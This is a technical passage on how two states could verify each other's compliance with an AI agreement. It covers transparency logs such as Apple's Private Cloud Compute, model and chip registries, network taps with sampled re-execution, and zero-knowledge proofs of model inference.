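1. Apple enters the measurements of all the software for a release in an append-only log.
2. It publishes the compiled software, so that researchers can hash it and compare it with the log.
3. Each server attests to the software it has loaded.
4. The user's device compares this report with the log, and encrypts its request only to servers whose software is listed.

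Millions of devices check the log before sending anything, so if Apple ran an unlisted version, its servers would receive no requests that they could read. The log therefore determines whether the service works, as well as helping an inspector reconstruct events afterwards.

However, a release could be in use for weeks before any outsider could examine it, because Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. On the same schedule, A could handle up to 900 million requests with a gateway whose code B had never read.

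Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. The virtual machine runs demonstration models, however, and its kernel and boot process differ somewhat from those on the real servers. Apple has also published source code for some key components, including the one that produces and checks attestations. It offers up to \$1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server's software, and up to \$100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

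*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple provides neither the full source code nor reproducible builds. An outsider can therefore match a published program to the log but not to the published source, and has to reverse-engineer the program to learn what it does. The researchers did this on the user's side and found that Apple's devices follow the PCC protocol, with some deviations.

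They also tested the live service. A device presents a long-lived token to show that it may use PCC, and a single-use token for each request. When the researchers overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, the server still answered. Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature, so somebody who had read it would have believed that the server was checking signatures, but the check was apparently switched off. The supposedly single-use tokens also worked between two and five times. The practical harm was small, because an attacker would still need a valid single-use token, and nothing in these results implies that Apple ran software missing from its log.

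The model was even harder to check from outside. Dittmar and colleagues repeated some of their questions and got the same results, from which they had to infer that the model stayed the same between December 2025 and early March 2026.

In 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware in this fleet, meant to guard against supply-chain tampering. Attestations for components that could leak user data rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. A and B could use both ideas if the vendors came from different countries.

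Google has a comparable service called Private AI Compute. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed the source code of a front-end server and how the service's transparency log matches the software. Such a review could cover code that A won't publish, but B would have to trust the reviewers.

PCC solves an easier problem than A and B's. Apple keeps the log, approves every release and writes the software on the phone that does the checking, so the arrangement would not reassure a rival. PCC also relies on users who want the protection, and A's intelligence service doesn't want it. In A's case, the attested model servers would have to do the checking that phones do in PCC, and reject unlisted gateways.

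### Registries of models, chips and training runs

AI governance researchers have proposed ledgers for several other purposes. A model registry would record each checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, and what the developer did with it. A's might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
3 Feb     checkpoint   3ad8f460...
20 Feb    tested       3ad8f460...
1 Mar     deployed     3ad8f460...
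9 Mar     checkpoint   88b1e6d2...
12 Mar    deployed     88b1e6d2...
```

B can see that A deployed a model on 12 March and entered no test for it, even though B knows nothing about either model. This works only if A enters the same salted commitment each time it logs the same model. If A used a fresh salt for every line, B couldn't tell that the model A tested in February was the one it deployed in March.

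Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of computing work, which they call compute accounting. Each data center records what its chips have done, others verify the entries, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In Shavit's example of 100,000 chips, the forbidden training run took 115,000 of the 3 million chip-days available in a month, so the registry would have to account for more than 96.2% of those chip-days to rule it out. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is not trivial for most ways of classifying the work, and it gets harder to make as better algorithms reduce the computing that a dangerous run needs.

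A registry could also track the chips, from manufacture to disposal. Ansari rates this as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced types of chip in 2023. Ansari cites a proposal to put the serial numbers on a blockchain. The case for a blockchain is stronger here than for A's filter, because chips pass between many companies and countries, and two owners might claim the same chip. But a blockchain can track only the serial number, so somebody still has to check that the number belongs to the chip. Ansari notes that methods based on a chip's physical quirks need more research.

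The most ambitious proposal would require signatures before a training run starts. Ansari compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and describes several versions. In some, every party must approve a large run, and in another the chips need a license from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. A might enter a commitment to its training plan in the ledger, the other governments would sign it, and A's chips would not start the run without the signatures. A shared order of entries would matter here because A could otherwise use one approval for two runs. A co-signed log could prevent this by marking each approval as used.

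No prototype exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative, the lowest grade in the taxonomy. The open questions include who chooses the signatories, who holds the keys, how much delay the signatures would add, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The last question looks especially awkward, because if silence counts as refusal, B can stop A's research by doing nothing, and if it counts as consent, A can proceed by submitting its plan when B's officials are unable to answer. B also needs to know what it is signing. A could state the size and purpose of the run openly and hide the data and code behind a commitment, but B would then be approving a plan it had only partly read.

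### A false entry, perfectly preserved

On 14 March, a user of A's model asks how to stabilize a nerve agent. The filter objects, but the gateway lets the request through, and the model answers it. The program that writes the log records this:

```
record 6,204,117
request     b71e09c4...   (salted)
verdict     block
enforced    yes
```

The last line is false. A adds the record to the tree, and that night ten witnesses check the new tree head against the previous one and sign it. B signs it too. In June, B picks this record at random and receives a valid inclusion proof. Ten years later the proof still works, and any attempt to change "yes" to "no" would be caught immediately, so the false record is as hard to change as a true one would have been. The witnesses only compared tree heads, and none of them saw the request or the model's answer.

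Google makes the distinction explicit in a log of its Android apps. Each entry is a claim by Google that a particular hash belongs to a particular Google app, and anyone with a copy of the app can check it. Certificate Transparency works for a similar reason, because the bank knows which certificates it ordered and can recognize a false one. But B has no independent knowledge of A's requests, so it can't recognize a false record by reading it, and it is even less likely to notice a request that A never recorded.

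A ledger still makes lying riskier, because A has to commit to a false record before it knows what evidence B will have later. Suppose an engineer defects in August with a copy of the model's answer and the salt for record 6,204,117. B can then open the commitment, show that the record concerns this request, and prove that A wrote "enforced: yes" on 14 March. Without the ledger, A could rewrite its log to fit the new evidence, perhaps by claiming that it had found and reported a fault at the time. But B can't count on a defector, so it needs a way to test A's records against the work A's machines actually did.

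## Testing the record by running sampled work again

A's log lists the nerve-agent request of 14 March as blocked, but the model's answer had to leave the servers through a cable. If B holds a fingerprint of everything that passed through that cable, A has to account for the answer despite the log entry. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in detail how to record the traffic and later rerun samples of the work. Nobody has built the complete system, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

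### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that existing data centers could add them, either at the connection to the outside world or between machines inside. Cankaya also wrote the working paper, which prefers to put a tap wherever a group of a few hundred AI chips connects to the rest of the building. In A's case, that would be the cable between the gateway and the servers that run the model. Recording then works like this:

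1. Requests go in and answers come out over the same cable. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. The tap hashes the data in groups of packets and signs the hashes. It makes no attempt to interpret the contents.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber. A glass splitter divides the signal so that A and B receive the same one, and A's equipment re-sends it at altered times, in case B's device has hidden a message in the timing.
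4. A recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
5. A keeps the traffic, which B never receives, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which requests.

The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, A and B each record when a hash arrives.

In the working paper, each hash covers an arbitrary slice of traffic, which might contain the end of one answer and half of the next. B therefore needs A's manifest to find a particular request, but doesn't have to trust it, because a wrong label will become obvious when somebody opens the slice. If each answer had its own hash, the scheme would be easier to follow and B could simply ask for answer 123. But the tap would then have to find where each answer begins and ends, and the added complexity would give an attacker more to exploit.

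The tap also has to be fast. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests on a link that carries 400 gigabits (about 50 GB) a second. On a 32-core server, the functions SipHash and AES-GMAC kept up with the traffic when packets held 1,500 bytes or more. BLAKE3 kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. No function kept up with the smallest packets, which could arrive at a rate of 595 million a second. Using the encryption hardware in an NVIDIA network processor would have saved space, but it reached only about 162 gigabits a second in Amodo Design's tests.

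These results are less encouraging for A and B than they look, because SipHash and AES-GMAC are secure only if their key stays secret. Amodo Design sees a possible advantage in this, since only B's device could then produce a valid fingerprint. But A needs the key to recompute the fingerprints and check that the tap isn't leaking. If B handed over the key, A could look for different traffic with the same fingerprint. The two states would probably need an ordinary hash function that anyone can compute, such as BLAKE3 or SHA-3, running on purpose-built hardware. Amodo Design intends to try such hardware.

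A and B could also make the job easier by agreeing on a slower link. At 4 KB a record, A's 10 million daily requests come to 40 GB, which the tested link could carry in less than a second. A link of one gigabit a second would still have about 270 times the capacity that A's requests need on average, but A would take more than two hours to load a new 1 TB model through it.

### Opening a slice

Days or months later, B picks some slices at random to be checked in a guarded, isolated room inside A's data center, so A's secrets never leave the building. The room holds at least three computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Like the information barriers in warhead inspections, the room is meant to let out only the conclusion.

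1. B sends in its choice of hashes over a one-way link.
2. A supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and whatever the computers need to repeat the work, including the model's weights.
3. Each computer hashes the traffic, compares the result with the recorded hashes, and pieces the requests and answers back together.
4. Each computer runs the work again and compares its output with the output in the traffic.
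5. Each computer checks whether the work complied with the agreement. For A's promise, this means running the common filter on the request. If the filter objects, the traffic shouldn't contain an answer.
6. The computers compare their conclusions, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. When nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

Suppose B picks the slice containing the answer about the nerve agent. If A supplies the real traffic, the computers will show that the filter raises a flag and that the model answered anyway. If A supplies anything else, the hash won't match. The false line in A's log doesn't help A, and leaving the request out wouldn't either, because the tap hashed the answer either way.

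The computers in this room have to run a frontier model, which requires chips too complex for anyone to inspect fully. The working paper's solution is to split each computer in two. A small, simple machine gives the inputs to ordinary AI chips but withholds the output that A claims. A doctored chip can still return a wrong answer, but it can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed output.

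According to *A system overview*, a check can stop early in three ways:

- A can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash. A has then failed the check.
- The computers get a different output from the one in the traffic. A may have given false details about the computation, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the work may not have been what A claimed.
- The computers disagree with one another. No result leaves, and somebody has to find out why.

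Only a missing or mismatched slice counts against A without further investigation. The working paper leaves open how the two sides should investigate disagreements, which is partly a political matter. Disagreements also leak a little information. B could program its computer to report a disagreement whenever it found something interesting, and would learn one bit each time, so the two sides need to limit how often this can happen.

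### How many samples B needs

Let $f$ be the fraction of requests that skip the filter. A request picked at random is innocent with probability $1-f$, and $n$ of them are all innocent with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

Solved for $n$, this is the formula that gave the number of chips to inspect for Shavit's weight snapshots.

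For a 95% chance, with A's 10 million requests a day:

| Share that skips the filter | Requests a day | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 299,572 |

A good rule of thumb is $3/f$ samples. This doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so 299 samples would work just as well for a service a thousand times as large.

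The formula holds only if A can't predict which requests B will pick and can't alter the record afterwards. The taps must also cover all the traffic, and the computers must detect every violation in the sample. If they detected only half of them, B would need 598 samples instead of 299. The result applies only to places with taps, so it doesn't cover a secret data center.

The bottom row of the table covers a hundred unfiltered requests a day, which may be all that A's intelligence service wants. If B checks 2,995 requests a day, it has about a 3% chance of catching one of these on any given day, and it needs 100 days to reach a 95% chance. That may be too late if A mainly needed the first answer. Random sampling is much better suited to violations that need a lot of computing, such as a hidden training run or an unfiltered service for thousands of people.

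The filter is a much smaller program than the model, so A and B could reduce this problem by running the filter again in the room on all 10 million requests and using random sampling only for the model. But A would then have to let every request into a room that contains B's computer, and might well refuse.

### An adversary who fears being caught

These numbers make sense only against a certain kind of opponent. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell called it a covert adversary, meaning one that will cheat if it can do so unnoticed but badly wants to avoid being caught. In the working paper's summary of their idea, such an adversary is deterred when

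$$p \times L > g,$$

where $p$ is the probability of being caught, $L$ the cost of being caught and $g$ the expected gain from cheating. If B's chance of catching A is 95%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. If the chance is 3%, the penalty has to be more than 33 times the gain.

This helps B a great deal, because a covert adversary loses everything if it fails once, while an ordinary attacker can fail a thousand times and try again. B can therefore add several imperfect checks, and A must get past each of them every time. A has one advantage, which is that it can build a replica of the system, practice on it in private, and then attempt only what worked there.

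The assumption seems reasonable for a state that benefits from the treaty and wants it to continue. It would fail for a state that had decided to leave and wanted a few months' head start. It also requires that a detected violation be distinguishable from an error. If honest work produced mismatches every day, A could dismiss a real violation as another glitch, and the effective value of $p$ would be much lower than the formula implies.

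### Why the same input can give different outputs

Unfortunately, AI chips do produce such mismatches. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4:   1004 rounds to 1000,   1004 rounds to 1000
1000 + (4 + 4):   4 + 4 = 8,             1008 rounds to 1010
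```

A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part in parallel and then combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software and often the batch size. A request that A's servers handled in a batch of 32 may therefore give slightly different numbers when B's computer runs it alone.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports how large these differences can be for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text for search. Changing the batch size altered the results by about $10^{-7}$ with 32-bit numbers and about $10^{-4}$ with 16-bit numbers on a GPU. With one 8-bit method, the results changed by up to 0.03, depending on what else was in the batch.

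A numerical difference of $10^{-7}$ gives a completely different hash and can also change what the model writes. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a rounding error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large open model answered the same question 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and gave 80 different answers. Rounding errors can also change a filter's decision near its threshold. A request that scores 0.4999999 on A's servers and 0.5000001 in the sealed room passes in one place and fails in the other, even though nobody has cheated.

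### Allowing for small differences

B could accept outputs that are close enough, but it is hard to decide how close they must be when A might exploit any tolerance. DiFR (divergence from reference) is a way to measure how close the outputs are.

Models usually choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

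$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The random numbers come from a seed, so two computers with the same seed draw the same ones. Under DiFR, B's computer takes A's answer and works out, at each position, which token it would have picked itself. If $\hat t$ is its own choice and $t^*$ is the token in A's answer, the score for that position is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

When the two choices agree, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose they differ, and B's computer gives a score of 7.31 to its own choice and 7.30 to A's. The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If A's token scored only 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, which is unlikely to come from rounding. Because B's computer already has the text, it can process the whole answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as writing it.

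Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they stored a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, DiFR distinguished the altered model from the honest one almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing the model's cache of the conversation to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version of the method compares compressed samples of the model's internal numbers instead of its words, and it detected the 4-bit weights after only two tokens. However, this version doesn't check how A chose the words, so A could write any text, run the approved model over it and record genuine internal numbers.

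Detection was worse when honest machines differed from one another. For the largest model, with several types of GPU counted as honest, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Detection was good again when the score gave more weight to rare large gaps, or when both sides used the same type of machine. Honest runs on one widely used program for running models also produced differences about as large as those from the compressed cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main analysis. A and B would have to agree on which software counts as honest before setting a threshold.

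DiFR would help B confirm that A is running the committed model, because a substitution leaves traces in every answer and B can combine evidence from thousands of tokens. It is less useful for judging a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues assessed their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, checking 2,995 samples a day would give B about 30 false alarms, and a covert adversary could hide real violations among them. Any tolerance also leaves A some freedom in its choice of words, which it could use to hide messages in ordinary-looking answers. Statistical checks can limit the size of such messages but can't eliminate them.

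### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that no tolerance is needed. The chip, the software and the batch size mostly determine the rounding errors, even though the errors look random. If A records these details, B's computer can make the same errors in the same places.

To test this, Cankaya ran several models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified software. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different physical cards of the same type. Results varied only for certain models with compressed weights, where the software let parts of the GPU add their results to a total in whatever order they finished. Switching to another routine for reading the compressed weights fixed this in one 8-billion-parameter model.

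Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, including each rounding step. B could therefore check work from A's GPUs on processors that B makes itself. In a test on 4,000 tokens, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers for one of the model's two main kinds of component. For the other, it matched four types of GPU exactly. The model had only 4 billion parameters and a simpler design than most frontier models, but Cankaya examined the code of a more complex model and found no new kind of arithmetic. The program does not cover some proprietary NVIDIA routines for short texts.

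Karvonen and colleagues say that exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice, but they have in mind a customer who wants to check an AI company and knows little about its machines. A treaty could require A to record everything that affects rounding, with the batch size in the log and the rest in the manifest. If A uses the 8-bit method from *Signed but Steerable*, it would also have to keep the contents of the whole batch, because the other inputs in the batch affect the result. In Cankaya's tests, the other inputs never changed it.

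Exact replay can also reveal undeclared requests through rounding errors. Suppose A declares a batch of 32 requests but adds an unfiltered one as a 33rd. The GPU may then split its sums differently, so the rounding errors in the 32 declared answers won't match those from a replay of 32 requests. This doesn't always work, because Cankaya found that neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size stopped mattering when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

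A could also choose software that gives the same answer at any batch size. One such version reduced a model's output by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek claims to have done it for its V4 model with minimal loss. B could then reproduce A's work more easily, but the 33rd request would no longer leave a trace. A treaty might therefore have to forbid such software.

Verde, another system, controls the order of operations so that different machines produce the same results. According to *A system overview*, it uses 32-bit numbers and gets identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU. B would not need to imitate A's chips, but A would have to change how it runs its model, and 32-bit arithmetic is slower than the shorter formats companies normally use.

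### Costs and missing parts

One goal in the working paper is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Another is a system that the two sides could install in weeks or months.

Repeating the work should take little computing. If three computers each repeat 2,995 of A's 10 million requests, they add about 0.09% to the original computing. Even ordinary processors might be enough. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, would occupy about three large server processors for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply this by at least ten, to 30 or more. Cankaya's pessimistic case, with ten times as many requests and much longer texts, needs about 275 processors before that multiplication. This figure seems to assume that the processors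 run at full speed. At the 60% Cankaya uses elsewhere, it would be about 460, and with the tenfold overhead B would need several thousand.

A more serious problem is that Cankaya counts each of the 3,200 requests as a separate sample, although they come from 50 batches of 64. That count gives B a 96% chance of catching A if it cheats on 0.1% of requests. But if A put its unfiltered requests into batches of their own, B would have only 50 independent samples, and its chance would fall to about 5%. B should pick single requests from many batches, even if that makes them harder to reproduce.

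Most of the cost will probably be in the taps, the sealed rooms and the guards. Amodo Design's prototype for hashing traffic needs roughly a full server for every link. The system also works only if a computer can reproduce A's outgoing traffic from what went in, but nobody has published what the traffic at such a link consists of. Each tap needs a device that removes hidden signals from packet headers and timing. Researchers have built one from a programmable network switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that a treaty would require. Cankaya also lists power supplies, secure installation and an alarm that A can't silence among the unsolved problems.

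The sealed room is the most sensitive part because B's computer reads A's weights there. Leaking even a few bits could matter, so the room needs stronger protection than the rest of the data center. It is easier to guard because it is small, perhaps three racks of equipment.

Taps record only data in transit, so the two sides would also need memory wipes to deal with stored data. Amodo Design found disks to be the main obstacle to wiping. When its engineers filled a 1 TB drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB a second, the drive averaged only about 160 MB a second. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's ongoing pilot, which combines taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s.

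### Checking a training run

The promise about the filter concerns a finished model, but A might also promise not to train a new one on certain data, or beyond a certain size. Training is harder to sample because each step depends on all the earlier ones. The usual approach is to divide the run into segments. A saves the weights at regular checkpoints and commits to each one, along with the training code, random seeds and data order. B picks a segment, and a computer repeats the training from the segment's starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

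Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2021, called proof of learning. Because of rounding, they had to accept results that were close to the record but not identical, and other researchers soon found ways to produce false records within that tolerance. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on proofs of training data, which are meant to show that a model was trained on a declared dataset. Besides rerunning segments of training, they tested whether each checkpoint showed signs of having memorized the data it had supposedly just been trained on. Shavit's weight snapshots would add evidence from the chips.

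Exact replay would remove the tolerance that made false records possible. But Cankaya tested only finished models, and training adds a stage that works backward through the model to adjust the weights. Some common software for this stage adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already tend to prefer predictable alternatives, because they make training more stable and easier to debug. Exact replay of training therefore looks feasible, but Cankaya's program doesn't yet do it.

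B also has to check a larger share of a training run than of A's daily requests. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and A has falsified 10% of them. By the sampling formula, B needs to repeat 29 segments for a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. That is 2.9% of the training run, compared with 0.03% of A's daily requests for a much rarer violation. If A has falsified only one segment, B would have to repeat 950 of the 1,000. With shorter segments, each check would take less computation, but A would have to save more checkpoints, at 1 TB or more each.

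Recording the traffic is harder too, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results over very fast internal links. The working paper proposes either putting the whole training cluster inside one monitored perimeter or placing taps on the internal links, though the taps could probably capture only random samples of the traffic. Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters can work at those speeds. B might also need a cluster about as large as A's, at least for a while, to repeat a segment. Newer training methods, in which separate groups of chips work alone and combine results only occasionally, might let B repeat one group's share instead.

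If A's and B's computers get different results for a long segment, the two sides can find where the results diverged without repeating all of it. Suppose the segment has a million steps. Both sides hash their weights at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they narrow the disagreement to a single step. A third party can then run just that step.

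## Proving a claim without showing the model

The sealed room works only if A lets B's computer read its weights. A zero-knowledge proof would make this unnecessary. A would run the check on its own machines and send B a file that B could use to confirm the result without seeing the weights or the request. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps such proofs as a "plan B", to use if they mature.

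### The statement

Let $C$ be a program that both sides know, such as the code of a neural network without its weights. A has published $c=H(r\,\|\,w)$, a salted commitment to its weights $w$. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, A claims:

> I know hidden weights $w$, matching the published commitment $c$, such that $C(x,w)=y$.

The program, the input, the output and the commitment are public. The weights, the salt and every number that the network computes along the way stay hidden. A proof system has to offer three guarantees:

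- Completeness: if the claim is true and A follows the protocol, B will accept the proof.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, A has almost no chance of making B accept. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates an error of $2^{-103}$ for a recent system.
- Zero knowledge: B learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

A sound proof shows that A knows weights that match $c$ and give the claimed output, which is stronger than showing that such weights exist. Many files share each hash, so weights matching $c$ almost certainly exist for any output A might like, even though nobody can find them. The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof, so B still learns anything the outputs themselves reveal about the model.

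To show that its filter $F$ allowed a request, A moves the request to the hidden side as well:

$$H(r_w\,\|\,w)=c_w,\qquad H(r_x\,\|\,x)=c_x,\qquad F(x,w)<T.$$

B sees the two commitments, the filter's program, and the threshold $T$, and learns that the score was below $T$ but not the score itself. For the common filter, B already has $w$, so A only needs to hide the request.

A couldn't prove this about the nerve-agent request of 14 March, because the filter flagged it. But A could prove it about a harmless request and claim that the model had answered that one. B should therefore insist that $x$ also matches the hash from the network tap, so the proof has to cover the hashing. The extra proving time looks manageable. Solberg's system takes 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of the hash function BLAKE3, so a 4 KB record would add about 0.2 milliseconds, plus the time needed to commit to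 the intermediate values, which Solberg hasn't measured.

### Turning a network into equations

Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so A must first rewrite its filter in those terms. Take a toy filter that reads two numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, replaces a negative total with zero, and allows the request if the score is below 20. With weights 3 and −2 and inputs 4 and 1, the score is 10. A has to show that its hidden numbers satisfy:

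```
a = w1 * x1                          12 = 3 * 4
b = w2 * x2                          -2 = -2 * 1
s = a + b                            10 = 12 - 2
(s, t) is in the table of max(0, s)  (10, 10)
19 - t is between 0 and 19           9
```

Replacing negatives with zero isn't an addition or a multiplication, so A shows that the pair $(s,t)$ appears in a public table of correct answers. Cryptographers call this a lookup.

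The arithmetic also wraps around because these systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number $p$. If $p$ were 101, a dangerous request that scored 105 would come out as 4, and A could prove that the filter had allowed it. Every equation therefore needs another proof that its numbers are too small to wrap. Solberg uses a prime of about $2^{31}$, which fits the hardware well but leaves little room, since a single sum in a large model can reach $2^{29}$ or $2^{30}$.

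B could check all the equations by repeating the work, but random checks are much cheaper. Suppose A claims that multiplying two matrices $U$ and $V$, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives $W$. Repeating the multiplication takes $10^{12}$ steps. Instead, B can pick a random vector $z$ and test whether

$$U(Vz)=Wz,$$

which takes about $3\times10^8$. If any entry of $W$ is wrong, the two sides will agree with a probability of at most $1/p$.

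In a real proof, B doesn't have the matrices. Most recent systems use a related method, sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge table of committed numbers to a claim about one random combination of them. A adds random numbers to mask the rest, then opens that combination. B doesn't have to be online, because A can derive the random choices by hashing everything it has already committed to. But this also lets A retry in private until the choices happen to let a false claim pass, which is one reason the error has to be as small as $2^{-103}$.

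### Why large models are expensive

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of running a model, but it is fairly quick to prove. The nonlinear steps take longer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, estimated total proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The main multiplication layers took 4 to 6 seconds of that total, while softmax, which turns scores into proportions, took more than half.

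Long texts make this worse, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For 16,384 tokens and a model of 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups. That is more than $p$, so the counters that track lookups could wrap around, and the system has to split the lookups into batches. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) likewise found that the length of the text mattered much more than the precision of the weights. Cutting the weights of the small model GPT-2 from 16 bits to 8 only reduced proving time from 104 seconds to 103.

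Exact replay can reproduce a GPU's rounding errors, but most proof systems avoid floating-point numbers and prove a statement about an integer version of the model. If A serves the original model, its answers will sometimes differ from the integer version's, and A won't be able to prove those answers. Solberg's solution is to serve the integer version instead. On one 32-billion-parameter model, the integer version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. When serving 32 requests at once, the integer version generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version.

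A might not accept this for its frontier model. It should matter less for the common filter, because A and B have to build that anyway and could design it to use integers from the start.

### What a proof costs now

Earlier systems were very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a general-purpose compiler that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 GPU. Karvonen and colleagues note that it also needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights. At zkLLM's rate, the 300 or so samples that B needs to catch a 1% violation would take

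$$300\times803\text{ s}=240{,}900\text{ s}\approx67\text{ GPU-hours}.$$

zkLLM may be slower than its published time suggests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a re-run of zkLLM's public code that took 47.8 seconds per layer, or 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, nearly twice the published time. The comparison is rough because the re-run used a different version of the GPU and the published time was for a 40-layer model.

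Two systems from 2026 are much faster. Sable proved a pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Solberg, the system proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 when it processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together.

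| System | Tokens per sample | GPU time for 300 samples | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 | 67 hours | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 | 7.7 hours | No |
| FlashProve | 1,024 | 46 minutes | Yes |

The GPUs, models and lengths differ, so the table shows only the rough scale of the improvement. Proving is still far slower than running the model, by a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, according to Solberg. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

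Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. At 300 samples a day, B would have A's model in about two months. Sable suits the common filter better, since the filter's weights aren't secret, but Sable's proofs also reveal something about the requests. The proofs are large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and B would need 19 seconds on one processor core to check each one.

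FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 MB. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. This seriously limits its use for long answers, because the proof doesn't check random sampling, and A could cut an answer short without B noticing. But a one-token proof could be enough for a filter that answers with a single word, "allow" or "block".

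A could avoid sending requests into the sealed room if it proved the filter's verdict on all 10 million of them each day. If each request took 1,024 tokens and the filter were as large as Maverick, FlashProve would need about 1,070 H100s running around the clock. A smaller filter would need fewer, but the savings would not be proportional to its size. In the estimates by Liang and colleagues, a model with a hundredth of the parameters still took about an eighth of the time. By that ratio, A would need around 130 GPUs, which is a lot for a filter but probably acceptable to a state worried about nerve agents.

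Each FlashProve commitment can also be used for at most 688,127 batches. With 24 requests in a batch, A would use one up in less than two days if it proved every request. If it proved 300 requests a day, the commitment would last about 150 years.

### Proving less

A can commit to all the intermediate values of a pass and prove only the parts that B selects. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports testing this approach on models up to Llama-2-70B, although the largest test was a single run. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) sacrifices more for speed. It follows a path of individual neurons through the network and opens the values along it. Committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a pass of a model that size. But B sees the weights along each path, so A wouldn't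 want to answer many such challenges about a secret model.

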